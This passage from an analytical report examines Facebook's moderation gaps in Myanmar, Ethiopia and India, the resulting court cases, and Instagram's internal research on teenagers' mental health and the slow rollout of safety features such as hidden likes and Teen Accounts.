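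The gaps also make each other worse. A company without reviewers can't label the examples needed to train a classifier, and without a classifier it has to wait for users to report posts. If reporting is difficult, few reports arrive and the country looks calmer than it is. Several of the emergency "break-the-glass" measures that Facebook used in the United States in 2020 demoted posts according to a classifier's confidence, which is impossible in a language that has no classifier.

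Sophie Zhang, the data scientist Facebook fired in 2020, wrote in an internal memo that the company habitually ignored situations it didn't think posed a significant public relations risk, according to Gizmodo. That left mid-level employees like her to make decisions that could affect whole countries. The neglected cases she listed included Azerbaijan, Bolivia and Honduras, but also Spain, Brazil and India, so small market size can't fully explain the neglect. Zhang worked on fake accounts rather than hate speech, but both needed staff time that managers had to ration.

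### Myanmar: years of warnings, then a rush to hire

In 2012, 1.1 per cent of people in Myanmar used the internet. By 2018, Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, according to the Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018). For years, human rights activists and researchers told the company that people were using the site to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country.

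The warnings reached people responsible for the region. Stecklow describes a private Facebook group where activists and researchers told company employees, including a policy chief for Asia Pacific, about numerous problems with the multi-step process for reporting a post. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked in Myanmar, later said, "It couldn’t have been presented to them more clearly". MIT Technology Review's *Facebook still can’t shake hate speech in Myanmar* reports that he also said the company did not take the necessary steps.

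Employees' messages in that group show that in 2014 Facebook had only one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015. Other reviewers, based in Manila, handled Myanmar content in English. One of them told Stecklow that when hate speech came up in a language the team didn't understand, "we would say, ‘I don’t know the language’". Software was not much help, because Burmese fonts often display in ways that Facebook's systems could not easily interpret.

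In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, and about 700,000 people fled. Most of Facebook's response came the following year, under heavy outside pressure.

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired a United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission, said social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. There, he told reporters, "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media", according to Time. In April Zuckerberg promised US senators dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. By June an outsourced operation in Kuala Lumpur, code-named Project Honey Badger, had about 60 people reviewing reports, but Facebook still had no employees in Myanmar. Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims, the vast majority of which were still online in early August, Stecklow reports. The day after Reuters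 published its article, Facebook said it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate speech", according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*.

The UN mission published its findings on 27 August 2018. Silicon Republic reports that the mission called for senior military leaders to be prosecuted for genocide and described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective", although improved in recent months. Facebook banned a number of Myanmar accounts the same day. It had presumably prepared the bans beforehand, so the UN's timetable may have affected only when it announced them. A longer UN report that September included a case in which people had called for the murder of a human rights worker. The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018) reports that the UN raised the case with Facebook five times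 without success. More Burmese speakers would not necessarily have solved that case, because the UN had already told the company about it.

Facebook also paid for an outside study by BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR worked on it from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control, according to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Facebook published the result that November. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), the company's product policy manager, Warofka, accepted the conclusion that before 2018 "we weren’t doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence. Facebook had released criticism it commissioned rather than suppressing it, but its admission was narrower than many headlines implied. It conceded there that it had policed other people's misuse badly, but did not address whether its ranking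 had helped them. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the BSR report "anodyne" and argued that journalists had mistaken it for a confession.

Facebook did hire Myanmar-language reviewers and had 99 by November 2018, according to Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, or roughly one for every 180,000 users. The company also said that, of the hate speech it removed in the third quarter of 2018, it had found 63 per cent before any user reported it, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar that quarter.

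The 63 per cent is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech on the site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users post 100,000 hateful items and the company removes 10,000, of which its software found 6,300 first. The proactive rate is 63 per cent, but 90 per cent of the hateful items are still up. The improvement came too late for the Rohingya who died or fled in 2017, but it is good evidence that the detection tools had begun to work in Burmese. The rate doesn't measure how much hate speech people in Myanmar still saw, so the improvement falls short of a demonstrated fix by the definition used here.

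Hate speech has persisted in Myanmar since 2017. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a year of monitoring in which the group found 612 actionable posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, and assessed 232 on Facebook in detail. Without knowing how many posts the group looked through, we can't tell from these counts whether the problem is larger or smaller than in 2017.

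### What the company knew about Myanmar

Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) went further than BSR. It concluded that Meta "knew or should have known" that its algorithms were greatly increasing the spread of anti-Rohingya content, and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. The full report, *The social atrocity*, argued that Meta therefore owed survivors a remedy.

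"Knew or should have known" combines two claims, and the second is better supported. The activists' messages are good evidence that Facebook knew people were using the site for incitement. But it could only have known that its own algorithms were making this worse in Myanmar if somebody at the company had studied the question. The internal presentation had linked Facebook's recommendations to the growth of German extremist groups a year before the killings, so the company had reason to check what its tools were recommending in a country where activists were already warning of violence.

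Facebook adopted the MSI target in January 2018, months after the mass killings began, so MSI cannot have caused them. Some common criticism of Facebook's ranking overlooks this timing, and can only apply to the engagement ranking the company used before MSI.

Rohingya refugees asked Facebook for reparations, including money for education in the camps in Bangladesh. Amnesty reports in *The Social Atrocity* that Meta refused and, despite partly acknowledging a role in the violence, had provided no effective remedy by the time the report was published.

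### Country tiers, Ethiopia and India

By late 2019 Facebook had a formal system for allocating moderation resources among countries. Before several large elections, a group of employees put the United States, Brazil and India in "tier zero", the highest priority, and other countries in lower tiers, according to Business Insider, which cites The Verge's reporting on the leaked documents.

*The tier list*, an account of the same documents in the newsletter Platformer, reports that Facebook lacked misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia, though it had designated all three as countries at the highest risk in 2020. It also had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia. By December 2020, a programme had placed language experts in six of the ten tier-one countries and in none of the tier-two countries. Facebook had promised to improve in Myanmar more than two years earlier.

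Miranda Sissons, the company's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that this way of allocating resources followed good practice recommended by the UN. Having tiers is reasonable, since no company can cover every country equally and the gravest risks should come first. But Ethiopia still lacked the tools even though Facebook had assessed it as one of the gravest risks, so the result fell short of the principle Sissons cited.

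In its other replies, Facebook cited totals. Spokespeople said it had invested $13 billion in safety and hired more than 40,000 people to work on it, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From 'The Facebook Papers'*. They also told the consortium of news organisations that native speakers reviewed content in over 70 languages and that the company had hired more people with experience of Myanmar and Ethiopia, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. These claims may all be true, but they don't answer the complaint, which was about how the company distributed its resources. A language could count towards the 70 with only one reviewer, which is all Facebook had for Burmese at one point in 2014.

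War between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) began in the north of the country in November 2020. Almost a year earlier, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, David Kaye, had urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for Ethiopian civil society to report dangerous posts. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook had "trusted partners" in the country, some of whom said the company was complacent about their reports. One recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) reports that local fact-checkers lacked staff and technical tools, and that intimidation drove one of them out of the country.

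In an opinion piece, Gathimba also argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect MSI. The evidence for this is mixed. Zuckerberg's reported condition on reshares fits the argument, but Ethiopia and Myanmar were among the few exceptions, where Facebook was already making wider changes. Those changes were the closest the company came to a fix in either country. They applied by default, and in Ethiopia they began before the war, but there is no published measurement of their effect in either country.

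India was in tier zero, and Facebook had large teams there to protect elections and work with civil society groups. Yet the leaked documents indicate that Indian users lacked important safeguards that were common in English-speaking countries, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. India's high priority evidently brought managers' attention but did not guarantee tools that could read what people posted. Facebook also timed its "war rooms" and dashboards around elections, although hatred between communities continues after the vote.

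In early 2019 a Facebook employee created a test account in India and followed the pages and groups that the company's algorithms recommended. According to Digital Planet's *The saviour complex of Facebook’s critics*, the tester met a "near constant barrage of polarising nationalist content, misinformation, and violence and gore", including anti-Muslim posts and a picture of a man holding a severed head wrapped in a Pakistani flag. This inexpensive test showed that the recommendations could lead a new user to such material without a search, but a single account that accepts every suggestion can't be used to measure how common the experience was.

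### Did the posts or the ranking cause violence?

There is strong evidence that Facebook carried incitement. Reuters collected examples, and the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which gathers evidence for criminal prosecutions, analysed posts on 43 Facebook pages. The Mechanism concluded that the military had secretly built a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya in a "systematic and coordinated" way, with a potential audience of millions (The Star, *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, 2024).

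This kind of content analysis can show who published the material and what it said, but not how many more people saw it because of Facebook's ranking. People who already followed the military's disguised pages could have seen the posts in a chronological feed too. The obvious remedy for that part of the campaign was to find and remove the network, which takes investigators who know the country.

Measuring the contribution of ranking would take an experiment. Facebook could have given some users in Myanmar or Ethiopia an unranked feed and compared how much hateful content they and other users saw, as in the American election experiment of 2020. Without such a test, the best available evidence is indirect. It consists of the company's finding that toxic and violent posts were unusually common among reshares, and the Indian test account. This evidence makes it likely that ranking and recommendations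 increased exposure to hatred in these countries, but the size of any increase is unknown.

An effect on violence is even harder to establish, because an A/B test on individual feeds can't measure attacks on villages. Researchers would need to compare the number of attacks across places that gained or lost access to Facebook for reasons unrelated to ethnic tension, such as the order in which a phone company built its masts. They would also have to account for the army, which could attack a village regardless of what its neighbours had read. Posts may have mattered mainly by persuading civilians to join in or look away, which would barely show up in a count of attacks.

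Darusman, of the UN mission, said social media had "substantively contributed" to the level of acrimony and conflict, but the mission wrote in its report that the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence still needed examination. Amnesty's finding of a substantial contribution is a reasonable judgement about responsibility, based on documents and testimony, but it doesn't measure the size of that contribution.

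The link between posts and violence can be easier to trace in an individual killing. In October 2021 Facebook posts in Ethiopia identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the TPLF. Some commenters complained that the posts would merely warn him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025), by the Katiba Institute, a co-petitioner in his family's lawsuit, adds that his home address had been made public. Witnesses and phone records might show whether the killers acted on the posts. If the killers did, Facebook's failure to remove the posts would matter whether or not its algorithm had promoted them.

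### The claims in court

No court has yet decided whether Facebook contributed to violence in either country. In the American case, two Rohingya women sued Meta over the destruction of their villages and sought at least $150 billion for a proposed class of refugees. A district judge dismissed the claim because they had filed it too late. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 28 April but relied instead on Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects internet companies from liability as the publisher of what their users post.

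The women had alleged three design defects: Facebook rewarded extreme posts with likes and comments, amplified them, and gave users no way to report a post in Burmese. The court had already held in earlier cases that choosing which posts to show and failing to moderate them both count as publishing. A 2025 ruling against Twitter had left some room for claims about faulty reporting tools. But the women's lawyers mentioned the English-only reporting system only once in their opening brief, and the judges held that they had forfeited the argument. The judges therefore did not decide the substance of the claim most closely related to the shortage of language coverage.

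All three judges followed precedent while criticising it. Two urged the full court to reconsider whether immunity should cover recommendations, and the third wrote that the court had turned the law into an all-purpose shield. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, accused them of judicial activism because they could have upheld the dismissal solely because the suit was filed too late. In May, the women asked for a rehearing by 11 judges. Meta opposed the request in June, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its reading of the law (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

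The Kenyan case has gone better for the plaintiffs. Professor Meareg's son Abrham filed it in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser. Fisseha says false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that the plaintiffs want a $2.4 billion fund for victims. Meta replied that it had no employees in Kenya, that the country's constitution did not apply to events abroad, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in American courts.

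On 3 April 2025, in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Judge Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's application to strike out the case. Moderators in Nairobi had reviewed posts for other African countries until March 2023, and he held that his court had jurisdiction over their acts or omissions even if the harm occurred elsewhere. Surviving a strike-out application is a low bar, because Kenyan judges strike out only plainly hopeless cases. Amnesty International, an interested party in the case, reports in *Kenya* (2025) that Meta asked for permission to appeal.

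The judge referred the case to the Chief Justice, who was to appoint at least three judges to hear it. One issue the judge certified was whether there is intentional algorithmic bias between regions. The petitioners also claim that Meta discriminated against users in Africa by treating users elsewhere better, which would put the allocation of safety resources before a court. They have since applied to add new evidence, and the High Court set 12 November 2026 to hear Meta's objections, Gathimba reports. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya's High Court on Thursday* reports that the court had not ruled on any of the allegations by then, four years after the filing.

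## Teenagers' mental health: what Instagram's research found and what the company shipped

The documents that Frances Haugen leaked include 19 studies about teenagers on Instagram, with 70 distinct recommendations, according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Managers acted on some of the recommendations, but they tended to release a change first as a setting that teenagers had to find and turn on. Private accounts and break reminders each took about five years to go from an internal recommendation to a default for most teenagers.

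Teenagers were commercially important to Instagram. About 22 million US teenagers opened it each day, compared with five million who opened Facebook, according to *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), the Wall Street Journal article that made the research public.

### The body-image studies

The best-known finding is a 2019 slide title: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 presentation put the figure at 32 per cent among teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

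The number comes from "Hard Life Moments", a survey of 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 and over in the United States, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and India. Each person answered yes or no to six randomly chosen questions about problems they might have had in the past month, on Instagram or anywhere else. People who said yes then got further questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Few respondents reached these further questions for any one problem. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the question about body image, according to the notes Facebook later added to its *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*.

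A result of 32 per cent from a simple random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. This sample was neither random nor adjusted for people who didn't respond, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Later studies were much bigger but got less attention. In April 2020 researchers reported on a survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India. About 37 per cent of the girls said that other people's Instagram posts "often" or "very often" made them feel worse about their appearance or body. In December 2020 the company surveyed 50,590 people of all ages in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 48 per cent said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram, and 37 per cent said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. Among all users, the figures were 33 and 26 per cent.

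Researchers also found that fashion, beauty, relationships and pop stars who emphasise their bodies were among the topics most closely linked to appearance comparison. Such topics made up about a quarter of what people saw on Instagram and a third of what teenage girls saw. Girls saw five posts from top accounts for every post from a friend. In March 2021 the researchers recommended showing less celebrity content of this kind and more from close friends. Wells and colleagues report that another employee objected on the internal message board that celebrities with perfect lives were key to the app. Unlike the four remedies described below, this proposal would have changed how Instagram ranks posts.

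The "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" of October 2019 combined focus groups of 40 teenagers in Los Angeles and London with an online survey. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) reports that the survey had 1,221 American and 1,282 British respondents, and that some of the Deep Dive's charts merged the answers to two separate questions without explaining how. Most of the teenagers said that Instagram had a positive effect on their mental health, but those dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to call the effect negative.

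### Meta's objections and the limits of self-reports

The company published its reply before releasing two of the slide decks. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, argued that the Journal had taken the worst result from a mostly favourable chart. For 11 of the 12 problems in the chart, all except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse.

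| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |

Raychoudhury also pointed out, correctly, that "one in three" referred to girls who already had body-image problems, not to all teenage girls, although the Journal had included that qualification when it quoted the slide. The correction matters less because the larger surveys covered teenage girls in general, and more than a third of them said Instagram posts often made them feel worse about their bodies.

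The objection is stronger against the Journal's report that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of Americans traced them to Instagram. Facebook noted on the slide that the calculation left out everyone who said that none of their problems had started on Instagram, which alone roughly doubled the estimates. Only 16 of the roughly 2,600 people surveyed said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram. The company called this "about 1%", though it is closer to 0.6%. With so few cases, nobody can say much about how common the experience is.

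Throughout its notes, the company insisted that the studies could not establish cause and effect, and it called the wording of some of its researchers' titles "myopic". The objection about cause and effect is fair, but it applies equally to the favourable results. A girl's opinion that Instagram eased her loneliness is no better evidence of the app's effects than another girl's opinion that it worsened her body image.

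People are poor judges of what causes their moods. In a 2020 study, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues asked teenagers whether social media or phones harmed their mental health, and most said yes. But a newsletter by Feifer quotes her as saying that when researchers connect use to objective measures, "there is very little to no connection". Teenagers have heard for years that social media is bad for them and may repeat it. They may also miss a real effect.

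Self-reports are much better evidence of events and feelings than of causes. A teenager can say whether a stranger sent her a sexual message last week without having to work out cause and effect.

### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, who had led work on user safety at Facebook until 2015, returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019 and helped to design a survey of such events. From 27 June to 8 July 2021 the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, which staff shortened to BEEF, asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm in the previous seven days. CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by a campaign group that obtained the results, gives these figures for users of all ages:

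- 30.3 per cent saw what they considered misinformation.
- 25.3 per cent witnessed hate.
- 11.9 per cent received unwanted sexual advances.
- 6.7 per cent saw self-harm content.

A further 19.2 per cent said other people's posts had at some time made them feel worse about themselves. Of users aged 13 to 15, 54.1 per cent reported at least one kind of harm in the past week, compared with 31.2 per cent of those aged 45 and over.

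On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg that 24.4 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, 21.8 per cent had been the target of bullying and 39.4 per cent had experienced negative comparison. Béjar (2023) explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that these are percentages only of the users in that age group who had had some bad experience. Multiplying them by 54.1 per cent, the share who had, gives a rough estimate for the whole age group of about 13 per cent for unwanted advances, 12 for bullying and 21 for negative comparison. People still quote the higher figures, but the lower ones are bad enough, with roughly one in eight of these children receiving unwanted advances in a single week.

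The survey also has weaknesses. Users who had a bad week may have been more willing to answer, and each person decided what counted as hateful or unwanted. But it was large, and it asked people about their recent experiences rather than about Instagram's effect on their mental health.

Béjar's main complaint was that the company looked for harm in the wrong place. He told Zuckerberg that users reported only 1 per cent of their bad experiences and that the company removed the content in 2 per cent of those cases, or two removals for every 10,000 bad experiences. Much of what upset people broke no rule. For example, his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen", which moderators would have had no reason to remove. He wanted tools that let people say what had happened to them, and feedback to the person who had posted the comment, rather than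 more moderators.

Meta's usual public measure was prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. Shortly after the survey, an executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05 per cent. That figure is compatible with a quarter of users witnessing hate. If a user sees 500 posts in a week and each has a 0.05 per cent chance of containing hate speech, the chance of seeing at least one is about 22 per cent, not counting hateful posts that the rules allow. CCDH calls the prevalence measure a way to deny the problem. Meta's spokesman said in 2023 that prevalence and user surveys did not conflict, and that surveys had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments. He was right that the numbers are compatible, but Meta still chose to publish the one that sounded smaller.

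### Project Daisy: hiding the likes

The first remedy to get a full trial was one of the simplest. Teenagers had told researchers that they worried about how many likes their posts would get and deleted those that did badly. In one survey, 37 per cent of teenagers gave fear of getting too few likes or comments as a reason for abandoning a post. Instagram needs people to post, so it also had a commercial reason to reduce the pressure.

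Project Daisy hid the like counts on other people's posts, but users could still see the likes on their own. Instagram gave this version to 12 per cent of its monthly users from 14 November to 25 December 2019. Researchers surveyed people before the test and in its third and seventh weeks. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reproduces the results. The scores in the table are averages for younger users in week seven.

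| Measure | Without Daisy | With Daisy |
|---|---|---|
| How good they felt looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much they cared about likes on their posts | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often they compared their likes with others' | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easily they could see which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 |

Daisy slightly reduced how much teenagers and young adults compared likes, as it was meant to, but they felt no better. The effect on comparing likes was a correlation of 0.07, so Daisy accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in people's answers. A separate analysis in January 2021 found that it had reduced negative social comparison by 2 per cent overall. The working paper's main text credits Daisy with "positive effects" on teenagers' well-being, but that claim rests mostly on users' opinion that hiding likes would be good for them and others.

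Revenue fell by 1.0 per cent, give or take 0.9, and ad clicks fell by a similar amount. Bloomberg estimated Instagram's 2019 revenue at about $20 billion, so a 1 per cent fall would be about $200 million a year, with a range of about $20 million to $380 million. Teenagers gave 1 per cent fewer likes and 2.7 per cent fewer comments. Time on the app fell by 0.3 per cent for users as a whole, but there was no statistically significant fall among teenagers.

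The research team called shipping it on Instagram "a judgment call". The team tentatively recommended launching it there, largely because policymakers, journalists and academics liked the idea, but advised against launching it on Facebook, where adults cared less about likes. In a parallel test in Australia, teenagers on Facebook reacted much as they did on Instagram, but teenagers made up only about 5 per cent of Facebook's users.

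The company planned to launch Daisy on 3 March 2020, with a publicity strategy to "ensure credit ladders up to the Facebook company", but did not launch it that day. A later document set out the options of going ahead with adjustments and more research, or blocking Daisy because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Staff also told Zuckerberg in a 2020 slide that they had seen no change in overall well-being.

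According to Wells and colleagues, executives nevertheless argued that the press and parents would see a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. In May 2021, 14 months late, the company released an option to hide like counts on Instagram and Facebook, which was off by default. Instagram explained that some people had found the change beneficial and others annoying. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that hiding the counts didn't do much to change how people felt.

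The released version was a cosmetic patch by the definition used here, since it was optional and the stronger default version had failed to improve well-being. The test results suggest that the default version would have helped teenagers much less than critics usually imply when they say the company sacrificed teenagers' health for 1 per cent of revenue. The documents do show that executives valued the launch for its effect on Instagram's reputation after learning that it had little effect on users.

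### Filters, private accounts and break reminders

In October 2019 Instagram said it would remove face filters that imitated cosmetic surgery. Staff proposed making the ban permanent, and Mosseri, other senior executives, and outside academics and advisers supported the proposal. Zuckerberg rejected it, according to the working paper, which draws on CNN's coverage of a lawsuit by state attorneys general. The states say he did so in April 2020 and that he cited demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Meta replied that every major platform has filters and that it still bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss.

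A lack of data was a reasonable objection in April 2020. By January 2021, Instagram's researchers had surveyed about 100,000 people and matched their answers with what the respondents had seen on the app. They wrote that "sharing or viewing filtered selfies in stories made people feel worse". This was the sort of evidence Zuckerberg had reportedly found missing, although the analysis covered retouched selfies in general rather than surgery filters and was not an experiment. In January 2025, Meta closed its platform for filters made by outside developers, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products.

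Private accounts create a more direct conflict between safety and growth. Only approved followers can see what a private account posts, so strangers have less reason and opportunity to make contact. Fewer people can discover the account too, so it gets fewer connections, comments and return visits. Plaintiffs suing Meta claim in a brief, which Time reported on in November 2025, that in 2019 researchers recommended private accounts by default for all teenagers. They allege that the growth team then estimated Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result, and that the company didn't make the change in 2020 although its policy, legal and well-being teams supported it. Meta says that the plaintiffs rely on selected quotations and that the full record shows a decade of work to protect teenagers.

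In July 2021 Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16. It said that eight out of ten young people had accepted the default in tests. A wider change in September 2024 covered older teenagers and those who already had public accounts.

Break reminders have the longest history. In a July 2018 study of 20,000 American Facebook users, researchers found that 3.1 per cent had serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found hard to change. Among teenagers and young adults the figure was 4 to 6 per cent. The researchers suggested prompts to interrupt sessions that people felt were out of their control. Fitton and colleagues note that teenagers in the 2019 Deep Dive also wanted help limiting their time. A reminder to take a break was among the ideas they could choose from.

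Instagram released its optional "Take a Break" reminders in December 2021. It announced that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. An internal document reportedly showed that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used the feature. Both figures can be true, because the first leaves out teenagers who never set a reminder. By comparison, eight in ten teenagers accepted private accounts when these were the default. The two features differ, but the gap still shows how much the default affects use.

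| Remedy | Internal finding or test | First optional release | Became a default | Metric said to be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | Test in November and December 2019 | May 2021 | Not in the 2021 release | Revenue (down 1.0%) and ad clicks |
| Ban on cosmetic surgery filters | Proposal in 2019; selfie research in January 2021 | None, since it was a rule for everyone | Temporary ban in October 2019, then a narrower one | User demand, according to the states |
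| Private accounts for teenagers | Recommendation in 2019, according to plaintiffs | Already available as a choice | July 2021 for new users under 16; September 2024 for most teenagers | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, according to plaintiffs |
| Break reminders | July 2018 on Facebook; October 2019 on Instagram | December 2021 | September 2024, as a daily reminder after 60 minutes | Time spent, by implication; no published estimate |

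The delays don't all have the same explanation. Daisy's documents mention revenue explicitly, whereas the estimate for private accounts comes from a plaintiffs' brief. There is no public estimate for break reminders, although any reminder that works reduces the time people spend on the app. The company also had fewer resources for this work than some managers wanted. In August 2021 it turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying because staffing was "too constrained", according to the working paper. Litigation over several of these delays lasted until the August 2026 settlement.

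### Teen Accounts and what outsiders found

In September 2024 Meta combined several protections in Teen Accounts, which Instagram assigns to teenagers automatically. The accounts are private for everyone under 16 and for older teenagers who are new to Instagram. They limit messages from strangers, apply the strictest setting for sensitive content, mute notifications overnight and show a reminder to leave the app after an hour of use each day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

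On paper, Teen Accounts are the strongest remedy in this sequence because they are lasting and on by default. In April 2025 Meta reported 54 million Teen Accounts and said that 97 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. The high retention is unsurprising, since these users need a parent's permission to remove the restrictions. Both figures measure coverage, but whether Teen Accounts are a fix depends on whether they reduce harm.

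Béjar tested this in 2025 with academics from the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and several campaign groups, including the Molly Rose Foundation. They set up test accounts and tried to get past the protections as a teenager or a hostile adult might. In their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, they judged that 30 of 47 safety features no longer existed or were substantially ineffective, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked as described.

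Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools work. It added that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

These claims are about different things. Getting around a filter shows that it can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users. A feature can be easy to evade and still prevent much accidental exposure. Some of the campaign groups also want tighter regulation, and rating a feature "ineffective" required a judgment about where to set the threshold. Meta's claim is about averages, which are what matter for most teenagers, but the company did not publish the data behind it. Meta could largely settle the question by repeating the 2021 survey of bad experiences with teenagers who have the new accounts. If the share of 13-to-15-year-olds who received unwanted advances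 in a week had fallen from 13 per cent in 2021 to 5 per cent now, most people would care more about that drop than about a tester getting past the message filter.

In October 2025 Reuters reported on a newer internal study by Meta. During the 2023–24 school year the company had surveyed 1,149 teenagers and checked what Instagram showed them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5 per cent of what they saw was close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others. The researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether the posts caused the feelings or whether unhappy teenagers had sought them out. Either way, Instagram's ranking was showing these teenagers more of the material that the 2021 researchers had warned about. Meta said the study was evidence of its commitment to understanding young people's experiences.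 The study can't be used to judge Teen Accounts, because its data predate them. Meta tightened the content settings again in October 2025, modelling them on the PG-13 film rating.

### How much harm there was to prevent

Researchers disagree about how much social media affects adolescents' mental health. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zach Rausch think the case for harm is now strong. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in After Babel, the newsletter they write for, summarises their review for the *World Happiness Report 2026*, which examines the safety of social media as if in a civil trial. They sort the research into seven lines of evidence, three of which concern widespread direct harm to adolescents. The other four, they argue, show that social media substantially raises the risk of anxiety and depression and that cutting back improves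 mental health. They have also catalogued 31 internal Meta studies.

Sceptics emphasise how small the measured effects are. In a 2019 study, Amy Orben and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute used eight years of British survey data to follow changes in the same teenagers, and found very limited effects on the typical teenager. Orben told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that they were not claiming "there's no adolescent out there who is positively or negatively affected". Odgers and her colleagues reached a similar conclusion about young adolescents at the population level. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that existing research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Instagram came close to this position in *Using research to improve your experience*, where it called the research "mixed".

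Deactivation studies avoid some of the problems of surveys because they choose at random who leaves the platform. The largest is reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) and was part of the 2020 election project that Meta supported. Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave one of the platforms for six weeks and compared them with people who left for only one week. Leaving Instagram improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.041 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. This very small effect came mainly from women under 25, according to an exploratory analysis. Because the participants were adults, the result is only indirect evidence about 14-year-olds. Meta stopped a smaller deactivation study of its own, Project Mercury.

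Part of the disagreement is about averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Instagram worsens the mood of one teenager in ten by 0.4 standard deviations, a serious amount, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.04, which a sceptic can correctly call tiny. Yet one in ten of Instagram's 22 million daily teenage users in the United States is 2.2 million people. Internal findings that unhappy teenagers have worse experiences on Instagram are consistent with this explanation, but also with a simpler one, that unhappy teenagers blame Instagram for unhappiness it didn't cause. To test which is right, researchers would have to connect what individual teenagers see with how they feel over time. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, whose work the company liked to cite, complained to the Journal that outsiders "can’t study the active ingredient" because the platforms hold the data.

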